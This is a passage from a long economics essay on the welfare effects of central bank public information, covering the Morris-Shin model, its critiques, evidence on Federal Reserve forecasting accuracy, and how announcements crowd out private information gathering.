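Morris and Shin replied in the same issue of the American Economic Review, with Hui Tong of the Bank of England as a third author. Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) wrote, "We accept the conclusions in Svensson (2006)," but pointed out that the hurdle precision β(2r − 1) gets close to β as r approaches 1. At r = 0.9, a public signal has to be at least 80 per cent as precise as a private one for disclosing it to raise welfare. They said that whether a particular disclosure meets that standard is an empirical question and depends on the context.

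The two sides were partly answering different questions. Svensson's factor of eight applies to improving a signal that people already have, which is the choice central banks usually face. The hurdle matters when an institution is considering speaking for the first time on a subject where people have little public information and strongly want to agree with each other.

In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong also raised a new worry, that a central bank that shapes market opinion may later find only its own views there. And they questioned the original model's assumption that private and public errors are unrelated, because when conventional wisdom is wrong, the central bank may well make the same mistake as everyone else.

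### When the announcement repeats a shared mistake

Their example has two people and r = 1/2. Both people's private signals contain a shared mistake, z, as well as a personal error, ε_i:

x_i = θ + z/2 + ε_i/2

The central bank has two sources. The first is θ + ωz, where z is the shared mistake and ω is a positive number. The second is θ + ε_c, where the error ε_c is unrelated to anyone else's. The shared mistake and all the individual errors each have a variance of 1. The bank can publish either its best estimate from both sources or the second source alone.

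The best estimate is always the more precise announcement. Its error has variance ω²/(1 + ω²), compared with 1 for the independent source. If the bank publishes the independent source alone, people put a weight of 4/7 on their private signals and welfare is −17/49, or −0.347. If it publishes its best estimate, the private weight becomes

k = 2ω(2ω − 1)/(7ω² − 4ω + 3)

At ω = 1, this is 1/3 and welfare is −0.389, so the bank has made people worse off by halving the variance of its announcement.

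Svensson preferred ω = 1/2, for a good reason. A central bank that collects and averages many private signals ends up with θ + z/2, because the personal errors cancel and the shared mistake remains. Each person's signal is then a noisier copy of something the bank has already used. People rightly ignore their own signals, so k is 0, and welfare rises to −0.2. The more precise announcement raises welfare for any ω below about 0.81 and lowers it for any larger value. Morris, Shin and Tong said that a reasonable value of ω was open to debate and called for a more systematic study of correlated signals.

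Overreaction explains little of the loss at ω = 1. The correlated source is then equivalent to a person's own signal with extra error added, so she learns nothing from it. The bank dilutes the only source that is new to her when it mixes the correlated one into the announcement. Even if people used ideal weights, welfare would be −0.375 with the best estimate and −0.333 with the independent source alone. Putting too much weight on the announcement lowers welfare by about another 0.014 in both cases. Someone with no wish to match anybody would also prefer the less precise announcement.

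In the example, both policies are better than making no announcement, which would give welfare of −0.5. But the example does undermine precision as a measure of an announcement's value, because an accurate summary of what people already believe may be less useful to them than a cruder figure from another source.

### How accurate central banks are

When Svensson called a very noisy central bank unlikely, he cited *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000). The paper compares commercial forecasts with those that Federal Reserve staff prepare before each policy meeting. Christina and David Romer asked whether the difference between the Fed's forecast and a commercial forecast predicted the error in the commercial forecast. The 1996 working paper, *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, describes the test in detail.

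When the Fed staff's inflation forecast differed from a commercial one, inflation tended to come in close to the staff's forecast. If a commercial forecaster expected 5 per cent and the staff expected 4, for example, inflation tended to be about 4. Someone who had both forecasts would have done best to ignore the commercial one. The data ran to 1991 and covered three commercial sources, two of which were surveys of many forecasters. The result held when the Romers left out the sharp disinflation of the early 1980s, which the Fed's staff had predicted better than their rivals, and when they matched commercial forecasts with Fed forecasts from the month before. They attributed the advantage mainly to the Fed's larger forecasting staff, who seemed to be better at interpreting public information.

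Much of the Fed's advantage seems to have gone. If it had lasted, the harmful cases in the Morris-Shin model would have little relevance to American inflation. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2007) extended the data to 2001 and found that from 1992 the Fed's forecasts were more accurate than private ones only for inflation and only over a very short horizon. For output growth a year ahead, the best weight to give the Fed's forecast when combining it with a private one went from significantly positive to significantly negative. In those years, both the Fed and private forecasters generally did worse at predicting output growth beyond the current quarter than someone who always forecast its past average.

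The Fed kept its advantage longest for the current quarter, where a large staff can follow details such as changes in state sales taxes and discounts on cars. (Karl Whelan, as the paper discloses, used to work on the Fed's price-forecasting team.) In *Has the information channel of monetary policy disappeared?*, Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019) ran a similar test on successive windows of 60 policy meetings between 1984 and 2015. They found that the Fed's extra information about inflation and output in the current and following quarter weakened in the early 2000s, although it persisted for current-quarter unemployment and interest rates.

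One estimated break date for inflation is close to August 2003, when the Fed began to include guidance about future policy in its statements. Others fall in the early 1990s, around the time it began publishing minutes. The confidence intervals around these dates often span several years, so the match is suggestive at best. But if disclosure caused the change, the Fed's advantage shrank partly because the public had learned what the Fed knew, which is a point in favour of disclosure.

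The Fed's original advantage may have come partly from knowing its own plans. Its staff forecast inflation on an assumed path for interest rates, while outsiders had to guess the path as well. The Romers had doubted that this mattered, because the Fed did better even over horizons too short for policy to affect inflation. In *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2022) used futures prices to identify dates when investors expected roughly the same path as the staff. On those dates the Fed seemed to have no informational advantage. In the published version, Guisinger and colleagues estimated that knowledge of future policy accounted for roughly a quarter of the accuracy gap.

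The precision of a central bank's information affects what it should talk about. Morris and Shin suggested in 2002 that central bankers know their own intentions very well but may be no better than anyone else at judging the right level of share prices. Svensson agreed that central bankers know their own intentions well, and saw this as a further reason to expect a central bank's signals to be precise.

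In direct comparisons, Fed and private forecasts are about equally accurate. *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, by Chudik and Martínez García of the Dallas Fed, compares 318 Fed staff forecasts of consumer-price inflation over the following year, made between 1980 and 2019, with matching average forecasts from Blue Chip, a survey of professional economists. The Fed's mean squared error was 1.63 and Blue Chip's was 1.58. The Fed did better early in the period, and Blue Chip generally did better from the early 2000s. A simple average of the two forecasts had an error of 1.54, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

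These figures give a variance ratio of about one, far below Svensson's eight, but they are only a rough guide to α/β. The model's β describes what one person knows, and a survey average is usually more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it, so the comparison understates the Fed's relative accuracy. But both errors also include unforeseeable shocks, which pull the ratio towards one. If such shocks accounted for 1.5 of each figure, the remaining errors would be 0.13 and 0.08, and the Fed's would be about 1.6 times as large. Private forecasters have also read whatever the Fed has published, so their forecasts aren't private signals in the model's sense. And the Fed keeps its staff forecasts confidential for five years, so the comparison concerns what it could announce more than what it does.

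Even with generous allowances for all this, a ratio of eight seems unlikely for a broad measure like inflation. A public signal can more easily be worse than no announcement. At r = 0.9, it is worse if its variance is more than 1.25 times that of a private signal, and we can't rule that out from the forecasting record. Most of this evidence is also American. Binder and Sekkel, in *Central Bank Forecasting*, surveyed research on the Fed, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada, and concluded that central banks' informational advantage over private forecasters appears to have weakened.

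Fed policymakers and professional forecasters predicted inflation about equally badly during the pandemic. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compared the policymakers' median projection with two surveys of professionals. For inflation one year ahead, excluding food and energy, the policymakers' average error rose from 0.28 percentage points before the pandemic to 1.39 in projections made from mid-2020 to the end of 2023. The professionals' average error rose from about 0.35 to about 1.5. The policymakers did slightly better, though they also made their projections a little later, with more data. In December 2020 they expected inflation of 1.8 per cent in 2021, but it was 4.5. The Fed's forecasting staff also significantly underestimated the size and persistence of the surge, according to the *Retrospective on the Federal Reserve Board Staff's Inflation Forecast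 Errors since 2019*.

These look like the shared errors in the 2006 reply. Policymakers and professional forecasters used similar frameworks, and their projections moved closely together as they went wrong. A professional who checked her forecast against the Fed's in 2021 would have been reassured by the agreement but learned very little from it. Households, usually the worst forecasters of the three groups, did better than the professionals in those years. Households' expectations began to rise in early 2020 while the professionals' were falling, and households also expected high inflation to last.

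## How the result depends on what society gains from coordination

The thresholds for a harmful announcement all assume that agreement is worth nothing to society. Economists who dropped this assumption found that a more precise public signal can then always be beneficial, even if people behave as before.

### Taking one term out of the payoff

In the 2002 payoff, the L̄ term measures how far apart people are on average. Including it makes them compete to conform. If they all move closer together, nobody's relative position improves. A person gains when others disagree with each other, because that raises L̄.

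Suppose we remove L̄, so that people lose by being far from one another. Their choices stay the same. Suppose also that private signals have precision 1, the public signal has precision 1/8 and r = 3/4, which was the worst case for publication at that r. Without the public signal, the average payoff is −1.75, of which −0.25 comes from people's distance from the state and −1.5 from their distance from one another. With the signal, these two parts become −0.33 and −0.67, so the total improves to −1. People's numbers are still further from the truth on average, but they are also much closer together, which raises the average payoff now that L̄ is gone.

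The Strasbourg students played a game of this kind, in which both players were better off when they agreed. Their choices are evidence of how strongly people react to a public signal, but not of whether agreement has any social value outside the laboratory.

### The coordination motive a planner would choose

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, turned this into a general comparison. They imagined a planner who can tell people how to weight their signals but can't collect and pool the private ones. This planner would like people to act as if their coordination motive were r*, which may differ from their actual motive, r.

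Errors affect people's actions in two ways. The public signal's error moves everyone together, so the average action misses the state, which economists call volatility. Private errors scatter people around the average, which they call dispersion. When people put weight k on their private signals, volatility is (1 − k)²/α and dispersion is k²/β. If people would choose the best possible actions once they all knew the state, the welfare loss is proportional to

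(1 − r*)(1 − k)²/α + k²/β

r* is one minus the ratio of the welfare loss from volatility to the welfare loss from an equal amount of dispersion. In the 2002 game the two losses are equal, so r* = 0. If the loss from dispersion were four times as large, r* would be 3/4. The planner's ideal weight on the private signal is β(1 − r*)/(α + β(1 − r*)), which is the equilibrium formula with r* in place of r.

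When r* = r, people already use their information as the planner would want. The planner could always tell them to ignore a new signal, so better information can't lower the group's welfare, just as it couldn't hurt the lone recruiter. In equilibrium the loss is (1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)), which falls as either signal becomes more precise. People still give the public signal more weight than its accuracy alone warrants, but here the extra weight raises welfare.

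When r is above r*, people coordinate too much. Substituting the equilibrium value of k into the loss shows that withholding the public signal is better than publishing it when α is below β(2r − 1 − r*). This hurdle is the same as the original when r* = 0. A more precise public signal can do harm only if r is more than halfway from r* to 1. At r = 3/4, the hurdle is β/2 when r* = 0 and β/4 when r* = 1/4, and it disappears at r* = 1/2. The harm can therefore disappear even when agreement is worth less to society than to individuals.

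When r is below r*, people coordinate too little. More precise public information then always helps, but private information can do harm if r* is closer to 1 than to r. Suppose r = 1/4, r* = 3/4 and people start with only a public signal of precision 1. Giving each person a private signal of precision 0.44 raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.28, because people act on their private signals without taking full account of the harm done when their actions differ.

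These results assume that people would choose what is best for society if they knew the state. In an earlier version of the paper, *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information* (2005), Angeletos and Pavan also considered investors whose private return differs from the return to society. Even if r and r* are both zero, better public or private information lowers welfare if the ideal level of investment moves less than half as much as actual investment does, because investors can then more closely follow a return that is worth little to anyone else.

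The same paper contains an argument for vagueness in an efficient market. Producers who choose their output before they know demand want to differ from one another, so r is negative and equal to r*. More accurate information always helps them, but for a given accuracy, they do better when their errors are unrelated. A central bank's statement might therefore help them most if each producer interpreted it a little differently.

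### Investment and price setting

In *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities* (2004), Angeletos and Pavan had already described an economy where coordination is worth more to society than to individuals. Each firm earns a return of (1 − r)θ + rā per unit of investment, where ā is the average investment of all firms, and investing an amount a costs a²/2. When one firm invests more, it raises the others' returns but has no incentive to take that into account. The planner counts both what a firm gains from the others' investment and what they gain from its own, so r* = 2r.

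These firms would invest too little even if they all knew θ. At r = 1/4, each would invest θ, although they would all be better off investing 1.5θ. Better information also helps by making their investment respond more strongly to θ. Angeletos and Pavan show that welfare in this economy rises with the precision of both public and private signals at every spillover strength they consider (r below 1/2).

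*Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures* (Hellwig, 2005) studies firms that set prices before they know how much money is in circulation. Each firm sells its own variety of good and wants its price to be close to the others. A public announcement can make total output more volatile, as Morris and Shin feared, because firms rely heavily on it. But it also narrows the spread of prices. A wide spread is wasteful because customers buy too much from firms that guessed low and too little from firms that guessed high, even though the goods cost the same to make.

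In Hellwig's model, the gain from a narrower spread always exceeds the loss from any extra volatility. A planner would want firms to rely on public signals more than they do, so r* is above r. A firm that acts on private information makes the general price level, and therefore the demand for every firm's goods, harder to forecast, but it ignores this harm to other firms. So more precise private information can lower welfare.

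### Shocks and monetary policy

Angeletos and Pavan had presented the gap between r and r* in Hellwig's economy as a general feature of price-setting models. Angeletos later revised this view with Iovino and La'O in *Real Rigidity, Nominal Rigidity, and the Social Value of Information* (2016), which traced the gap to the monetary policy Hellwig had assumed. In Hellwig's model, random movements in the money supply are the only disturbance to the economy, so firms are trying to forecast movements that serve no purpose. A different policy could have removed the problem.

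In their own model, firms set employment, output and prices before they know the state of the whole economy. How much a firm wants to match the others depends on two opposing forces. When total income rises, demand for the firm's product rises, so it wants to produce more. But workers also become less willing to work, which raises wages and makes the firm want to produce less. Angeletos and colleagues consider it most plausible that the demand effect is stronger, which makes r positive. Whichever effect is stronger, r* = r as long as monetary policy delivers the output the economy would have if prices could adjust freely.

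The effect of information then depends on what causes booms and recessions. If the cause is changes in technology, firms ought to respond to them, and better public or private information always raises welfare. If the cause is changes in firms' monopoly power, the resulting swings in output are wasteful, and information that helps firms react to them generally lowers welfare. (There is an exception if monopoly keeps average output far below its efficient level, because better information also raises average output.)

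Monetary policy can add to either effect. When shocks come from technology, well-informed firms can foresee and partly undo a central bank's mistakes. When shocks come from monopoly power, the central bank may want to counteract it, but can do so only by responding to things firms didn't know when they set their prices. Better-informed firms tend to leave the central bank less room to do this, although the effect can be the opposite when firms must also choose employment in advance.

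*Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information* (2011), an earlier draft of the article, included a rough attempt to determine which case applies to the United States. Angeletos, Iovino and La'O matched the mixture of shocks in their model to published estimates for the American economy and found that technology shocks were prevalent enough for more information to raise welfare. The published article omits this exercise and disclaims any quantitative assessment, so the result is weak support for a general policy of openness. Real announcements about the state of the economy also tend to carry news about several kinds of shock at once.

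### Eight kinds of game

Ui and Yoshizawa (2015), in *Characterizing social value of information*, classified games of this sort by the welfare effects of public and private information. They found eight types, four of which are as follows:

- Better public and private information both always help.
- Private information always helps, but public information can do harm. The Morris-Shin game belongs here.
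- Both help when private signals are poor and both do harm when private signals are very good. In between, only public information does harm.
- Public information always does harm, while private information helps up to a point and then does harm.

The other four types have the same patterns with help and harm swapped. In one of them, public information always helps and private information does harm until it is precise enough, as with Hellwig's price setters.

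A small change in the setting can move a game from one type to another. In the discussion-paper version, *Characterizing Social Value of Information* (2013), Ui and Yoshizawa consider firms that choose how much of an identical product to make when demand is uncertain. With two firms, better public or private information raises expected profits. With three, better public information can lower them, and with four or more, better private information can too. But better information of either kind always raises the total of profits and consumers' gains.

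Ui and Yoshizawa also showed that private information can lower total profits when a very large number of firms compete, whether on output or price. Angeletos and Pavan had concluded that it always raises total profits in both cases, but Ui and Yoshizawa found errors in their proofs.

In one of their examples, a group of people contribute to a shared project. Better information always helps if they are uncertain how much the project is worth, but it always does harm if they are uncertain what contributing costs and there are at least three of them. This is because each contributor weighs the whole cost of her contribution against only her own share of the benefit. When the cost falls, a group of n people increases its total contribution n times as much as it should. With three or more people, the ideal increase is less than half the actual one, which is the condition for harm that Angeletos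 and Pavan found for misguided investors.

### Networks with unequal links

In Murayama's network model, welfare is the sum of people's full payoffs, including what they gain from agreement. When everyone has equally strong links, public information always raises welfare, and raises it more as the links get stronger. But it can lower welfare when a small, tightly connected group has many followers.

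Suppose private signals are nine times as precise as the public one, so someone who cared only about accuracy would give the public signal a weight of 0.1. If Bob and Carol put 0.95 of their weight on matching each other, they give it a weight of 0.69. They benefit from the public signal because it lets them agree. Ann, who puts 0.3 of her weight on matching Bob, is worse off. She learns something from the public signal about θ and about what Bob will do, but it also moves Bob's action away from θ, and she wants to be close to both.

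By Murayama's formula, one person like Ann isn't enough to lower total welfare. With these numbers, it would take at least 16 such people for their losses to outweigh Bob and Carol's gains. Ann can lose only if private signals are more than about 4.2 times as precise as the public one. She must also care about matching Bob, but not so much that the public signal becomes worth having as a guide to what he will do.

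These conditions are demanding, but some markets have roughly the required structure. Murayama points to over-the-counter financial markets, where a small core of dealers trade heavily with one another and many others trade through them. Supplier networks also have hubs, but those hubs have fewer links to one another, so harm is less likely. A regulator who doesn't know the network's structure can't be sure which case applies.

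### Are financial markets zero-sum?

Keynes's beauty contest was about investors, so a natural defence of the 2002 model is that it describes financial markets, even if it doesn't describe price setting or investment in factories. An investor who sells at 25 just before the price falls to 20 gains 5 at the buyer's expense. Anticipating the crowd makes her richer without making investors as a group any richer.

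In 2005, Angeletos and Pavan accepted that this motive presumably has no social value. But they treated the 2002 payoff as a shortcut, because deriving it from a proper account of how such a market works was an open question. In 2016, Angeletos and colleagues still listed the effect of dispersed information on financial trading among the important questions for research.

The defence also doesn't explain why society should care how close each trader is to the truth. If trading profits are transfers, a trader who is right about θ also profits at someone else's expense. Society might care because share prices guide companies' investment, but then what matters is the accuracy of the average opinion, which sets the price. As in Morris and Shin's example of a policymaker who cares only about the average action, people should then rely mostly on their private signals, and r* would be far below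 zero. The zero-sum argument could therefore support a harsher verdict on public information than Morris and Shin's. However, that verdict would depend heavily on private errors being unrelated, which is hard to believe of traders who read the same research.

Much trading also benefits both sides. *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (Hatchondo, 2005) studies people who trade because some are more willing to bear risk than others. Differences in what they know can hinder these trades. New information reduces that problem but also strengthens the effect Jack Hirshleifer described, in which early news destroys opportunities to insure. Neither effect depends on people wanting to match each other, so comparing r with r* can't settle whether disclosure is good for such a market.

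The zero-sum assumption is most plausible for short-term speculation, where traders mainly bet against each other, and much less so for a financial market as a whole. Murayama's dealers, by contrast, rely on one another to offload what they have bought, so coordination has real value to them, but public information can still do harm.

| Setting | r compared with r* | Effect of more precise public information on welfare |
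|---|---|---|
| Morris-Shin game | r is above r* = 0 | Can be harmful if r is above 1/2 |
| Same game with L̄ removed | r is below r* | Always helps |
| Investment with spillovers | r* = 2r | Always helps |
| Price setting in Hellwig's model | r is below r* | Always helps |
| Business cycle, technology shocks* | r = r* | Always helps |
| Business cycle, monopoly-power shocks* | r = r*, but the full-information outcome is inefficient | Usually harmful |
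| Network with a small, dense core | Varies from person to person | Can be harmful |
| Short-term financial speculation | r is above r* if trading is zero-sum | Unsettled |

*If monetary policy delivers the output that freely adjusting prices would produce.

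## How announcements discourage people from gathering their own information

All of these results take people's private information as given, but in practice people have to gather it. A forecaster buys data, calls firms and spends days on a model, and she may do less of this if a good official figure will soon be available for free. An announcement can therefore reduce how much people find out for themselves, as well as how much they rely on what they find.

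### Buying private precision

*The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition* (Colombo and Femminis, 2007) extends the Morris-Shin game by letting people choose how precise their private signals are. A public body first sets the precision of the public signal. People observe that precision, then buy private precision at a cost of c per unit. Both signals then arrive, and everyone acts as in the original game.

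If a forecaster buys precision β, her private error has variance 1/β. A share k of that error reaches her action, so it adds k²/β to her expected loss. (It takes her away from the state, which has weight 1 − r, and equally far from other people, which has weight r.) A little more precision lowers this loss by k²/β² per unit. She will also adjust k, but near the best weight a small adjustment makes almost no difference. She therefore buys precision until k²/β² equals c. Putting in the equilibrium value of k gives

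α + β(1 − r) = (1 − r)/√c

and so

β = 1/√c − α/(1 − r)

Once α exceeds (1 − r)/√c, she buys nothing.

Each unit of public precision displaces 1/(1 − r) units of private precision, where r measures how much people care about matching one another. If they don't care (r = 0), the exchange is one for one and they end up exactly as well informed as before. At r = 1/2, each public unit displaces two private ones, and at r = 0.9 it displaces ten. People who want to match one another treat a unit of private precision as worth only 1 − r units of public precision, so a small improvement in the public signal makes up for a larger cut in their own research.

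The table gives results for c = 1/16 and r = 1/2. Costs are divided by 1 − r, as Morris and Shin did with payoffs, so that they are in the same units as the squared error.

| Public precision (α) | Private precision bought (β) | Private weight (k) | Mean squared error | Cost of gathering | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
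| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A public signal of precision 1 halves the precision of the private information people gather, and the mean squared error of their judgments rises from 0.25 to 0.375. Yet their total loss falls from 0.75 to 0.625, because the effort they save outweighs the accuracy they lose.

Crowding out accounts for all the lost accuracy in this example. If people had kept buying 4 units, their mean squared error would have fallen to 0.22, even though they relied too heavily on the public signal.

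Accuracy keeps falling until α = 2, when people stop gathering information altogether. It returns to its original level only at α = 4, when the announcement is as precise as the information each person used to gather herself. With a less precise announcement, anyone who uses the forecasts without sharing the cost of making them is worse off than with no announcement, even though the forecasters are better off.

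### How much gathering is too much

Saved effort is worth a lot here partly because people were gathering too much information. Without a public signal, they each buy 4 units, but they would all do better if everyone bought 2.83, which would lower the total loss from 0.75 to 0.71. A better private signal brings a person's forecast closer to both the state and other people's forecasts. In the Morris-Shin game, the second gain comes at other people's expense, so the effort spent on it doesn't benefit society as a whole.

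Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, study this kind of gap in a much wider class of games and show that people can use their information efficiently and still gather the wrong amount. In the first row of the table, for example, people have only one signal, so they cannot give it the wrong weight, but everyone gathers about 40 per cent too much information.

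Whether people gather too much or too little information depends on the social value of agreement. If we remove the L̄ term again, so that agreement has social value, people make the same choices but now gather too little, 4 units when 4.9 would be best. An announcement of precision 1 makes them gather less, but it still reduces their total loss from 1.25 to 0.875 because it brings their actions closer together.

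Colombo and Femminis conclude that more precise public information raises welfare, however strong the coordination motive, as long as a unit of public precision costs no more than a unit of private precision. The best policy is then to make public information so precise that people stop gathering their own. This conclusion assumes that every unit of private precision costs the same.

### When each further unit costs more

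*The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2014) shows that public information is guaranteed to raise welfare only if the cost of private precision rises linearly. If each further unit of precision costs more than the last, as it might for a forecaster who learns less from her fortieth phone call than from her first, an announcement can reduce welfare.

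Crowding out is weaker when each additional unit of precision costs more than the last. As people gather less information, the marginal cost of gathering it falls, so they cut back less than they would if it were constant. The announcement therefore saves them less effort to offset the harm from overreliance. If the cost is proportional to β raised to the power ρ, where β is the precision of private information and ρ is above 1, a more precise announcement can lower welfare when r, the weight people place on matching others' actions, is above (ρ + 1)/(2ρ). This threshold is 3/4 when costs rise with the square of precision. As ρ grows, it falls towards 1/2, the original Morris-Shin threshold, because people hardly change how much they gather.

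Even where an announcement still does harm, the harm can be much smaller when people can choose how much information to gather. Suppose precision β costs β²/2 and r = 0.9. With no public signal, people choose a private precision of 1. If that precision were fixed, an announcement would need a precision of 0.8 to be better than silence. When people can reduce their private precision, 0.097 is enough. But at that break-even point, their mean squared error is almost five times what it was before the announcement, and only the effort they save on gathering information makes up for it.

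*Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) finds that the choice between the linear-cost result and the original one as a guide depends on how quickly the marginal cost of private information rises. It also finds that if a policymaker doesn't know how quickly that cost rises, full disclosure gives the best worst-case outcome in a class of games that includes the Morris-Shin game.

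Harm is more likely under a different model of the cost of acquiring information. In *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui 2022), people can design any signal they like, at a cost based on how much uncertainty it removes, measured by entropy. Better public information then reduces the total information each person has if and only if people want to match one another. In the Morris-Shin game, it can lower welfare once r exceeds about 0.38, a lower threshold than when private information is fixed. Here the harm comes from crowding out itself, and it occurs at levels of public precision where people already gather so little information that gathering less saves them little effort.

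That result is less alarming than the threshold suggests. By Ui's formulas, when r = 1/2 the harm occurs only in the top 4 per cent of the range of public precision over which people still gather their own information. Making no announcement is never the best policy in this version either, because people who start out knowing very little spend a great deal to learn more.

Announcements could become dangerous once the coordination motive reaches 0.38, 0.5 or 0.75, or they may never do so, depending on a cost curve that nobody seems to have measured for real forecasters. Results also conflict within the original Morris-Shin model. Maria Demertzis and Marco Hoeberichts added costly information to it in 2007 and found that this strengthened the case against disclosure, the opposite of Colombo and Femminis's conclusion.

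### Wanting to know what others know

In *Knowing What Others Know* (2009), Christian Hellwig and Laura Veldkamp argued that people who want to do what others do also want to know what others know. So when an announcement leads some people to gather less information of their own, others have less reason to gather it too.

In the second row of the table, where α = 1, a forecaster would do best to cut her purchase of private precision to 2.33 units if everyone else went on buying 4 after the announcement. If everyone else bought 2, she would also buy 2, which is the equilibrium. If nobody else bought any, she would buy only 1. When other people do their own research, their average action follows the state closely, so research about the state also helps her predict what they will do. When they stop, the announced figure predicts their actions better than her own research does.

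When the coordination motive is strong, people may stop gathering their own information altogether. In Ui's entropy model, when r is above 1/2, people might gather a lot, a little or nothing within a certain range of public precision, depending on what they expect one another to do. Above that range, nobody gathers anything. A slightly more precise announcement could therefore end a large amount of private research.

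Real forecasters also choose between sources, many of which are neither fully public nor fully private. *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games* (David Myatt and Chris Wallace, 2012) studies this choice. In Murayama's summary of this line of work, a signal becomes more valuable to each person as more people observe it. Analysts may therefore all subscribe to the same newsletter and share its errors even if a less popular one is slightly more accurate.

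Murayama also cites Manuel Amador and Pierre-Olivier Weill (2010) on a related loss that builds up as people learn from one another. Suppose latecomers see the average action with some noise. If people put weight k on their private signals, the precision of what latecomers learn about the state from that average is proportional to k². In the table, an announcement of precision 1 cuts k from 1 to 0.5, so what latecomers learn is only a quarter as precise. People who act early have no reason to take this loss into account.

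### A market that becomes lazy

In 2004 Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, then on the executive board of the European Central Bank, told the Wall Street Journal Europe that he saw a danger "that the market becomes lazy" if it was told everything in advance. Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz (2007) open *Listening Without Understanding* with his remark and then model the danger he described.

In this model, traders buy and sell an asset whose payout depends on the central bank's future interest rate, and they have no wish to match each other's actions. The central bank gives everyone a free signal about the payout, and each trader can also pay a fixed price for a private one. Traders also learn from the market price, which partly reveals what others have found out.

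As the central bank's signal improves, fewer traders buy private signals. The average trader ends up knowing less, because each trader who stops buying information also makes the price less informative for the rest. The gap between the price and the eventual payout can therefore widen until nobody is buying private signals. After that, making the central bank's signal more precise narrows the gap. In the Morris-Shin game with r = 0, by contrast, the drop in private information would leave everyone as well informed as before.

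*Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information*, the published version (Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2011), concludes that a central bank with information of intermediate precision should disclose less than it knows. This can be true even when the bank's information is more precise than any one trader's. Svensson's defence of disclosure, that central banks are rarely much less accurate than private forecasters, therefore doesn't resolve this version of the problem.

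### Testing the idea with student traders

In *Central bank communication and crowding out of private information* (2008), Menno Middeldorp and Stephanie Rosenkranz tested this model in a laboratory market at Utrecht University. They ran six sessions with 16 to 20 participants each, nearly all students. In every round, participants saw a free public signal, decided whether to buy a private one, and traded for 150 seconds. The public signal had five levels of precision, which came up in random order. The researchers used pilot sessions to choose levels that would make the share of participants buying private signals vary widely. They based the spread of payouts on past changes in the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and the private signal's typical error on the errors in economists' forecasts of that rate. After they dropped the first five rounds of each session as practice, 120 rounds remained.

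Participants bought fewer private signals as the public one improved, but the effect on prices was uneven. In the three sessions with more experienced traders, cutting the public signal's typical error from 90 to 30 units reduced the average gap between a trader's prices and the payout by about 17 units. Cutting the error from 30 to 10, where private buying fell fastest, increased the gap by 4.8 units. The cut from 10 to 5 reduced it by 5.4 units. The gap averaged about 19 units over the whole experiment.

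The evidence for harmful crowding out is the increase of 4.8 units, and it is fairly fragile. The increase was significant at the 1 per cent level across individual traders, but those traders shared the same 120 rounds, so their results were not independent. When the researchers used one price per round, the increase was significant only at the 10 per cent level by one measure and not at all by another. They also analysed the experienced sessions separately after graphs had shown a more consistent pattern there. However, errors rose over this range in five of the six sessions. The abstract of the later version, *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information* (Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2011), makes the suitably cautious claim that participants bought less information but the market's predictions deteriorated only where this effect was most pronounced.

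In a second laboratory market, reported in *Overweighting of public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2020), 118 students in Castellón, Spain, traded an asset that paid either 10 or nothing. They could buy as many private signals as they liked, each correct 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers added a free public signal of the same quality, traders bought fewer private ones and prices became less informative. The researchers attribute the less informative prices mainly to traders giving the public signal too much weight, rather than to the fall in private signals.

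To find out why traders did this, the researchers ran a version in which everyone received the same free signal but didn't know it was shared. Each trader had the same information about the asset as before, but could no longer use the signal to predict what others would do. The researchers conclude that traders overweighted the signal because they were trying to anticipate one another, even though the rules didn't reward them for matching. A less accurate public signal, correct 70 per cent of the time, had a weaker effect.

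Free information doesn't always discourage people from buying more. In an experiment reported in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* by Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, participants guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of its 100 balls matched the jar's colour. Participants saw four balls for free and could pay to see five more. The timing of the free balls mattered. According to *Free Information Acquisition* (2023), which covers the same experiment, participants who already had reason to favour one colour bought more information when they expected free information later. This can make sense if neither source alone would change their minds but the two together might.

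In financial markets, public information may weaken or strengthen the incentive to gather private information. It reduces a better-informed trader's advantage, but it can also make other traders less wary of her orders, so that those orders move the price against her less. Aoyagi's *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* presents a model in which demand for private information first rises and then falls as public information improves.

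### Do professional forecasters know less than they used to?

Outside a laboratory, disagreement among forecasters is the easiest thing to measure. In *The Role of Central Bank Transparency for Guiding Private Sector Forecasts*, Ehrmann, Eijffinger and Fratzscher studied 12 advanced economies and found that professional forecasts moved significantly closer together when central banks became more open, whether by announcing a numerical inflation target or by publishing their own forecasts of inflation and output.

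However, greater similarity is weak evidence of crowding out. In the example with c = 1/16 and r = 1/2, an announcement of precision 1 reduces the variance of people's actions around their average from 0.25 to 0.125. If people had kept buying 4 units of private precision, the variance would have fallen to 0.11. Forecasts converge whether people have cut back on their own research or have learned something useful, but the mean squared error rises to 0.375 in the first case and falls to 0.22 in the second.

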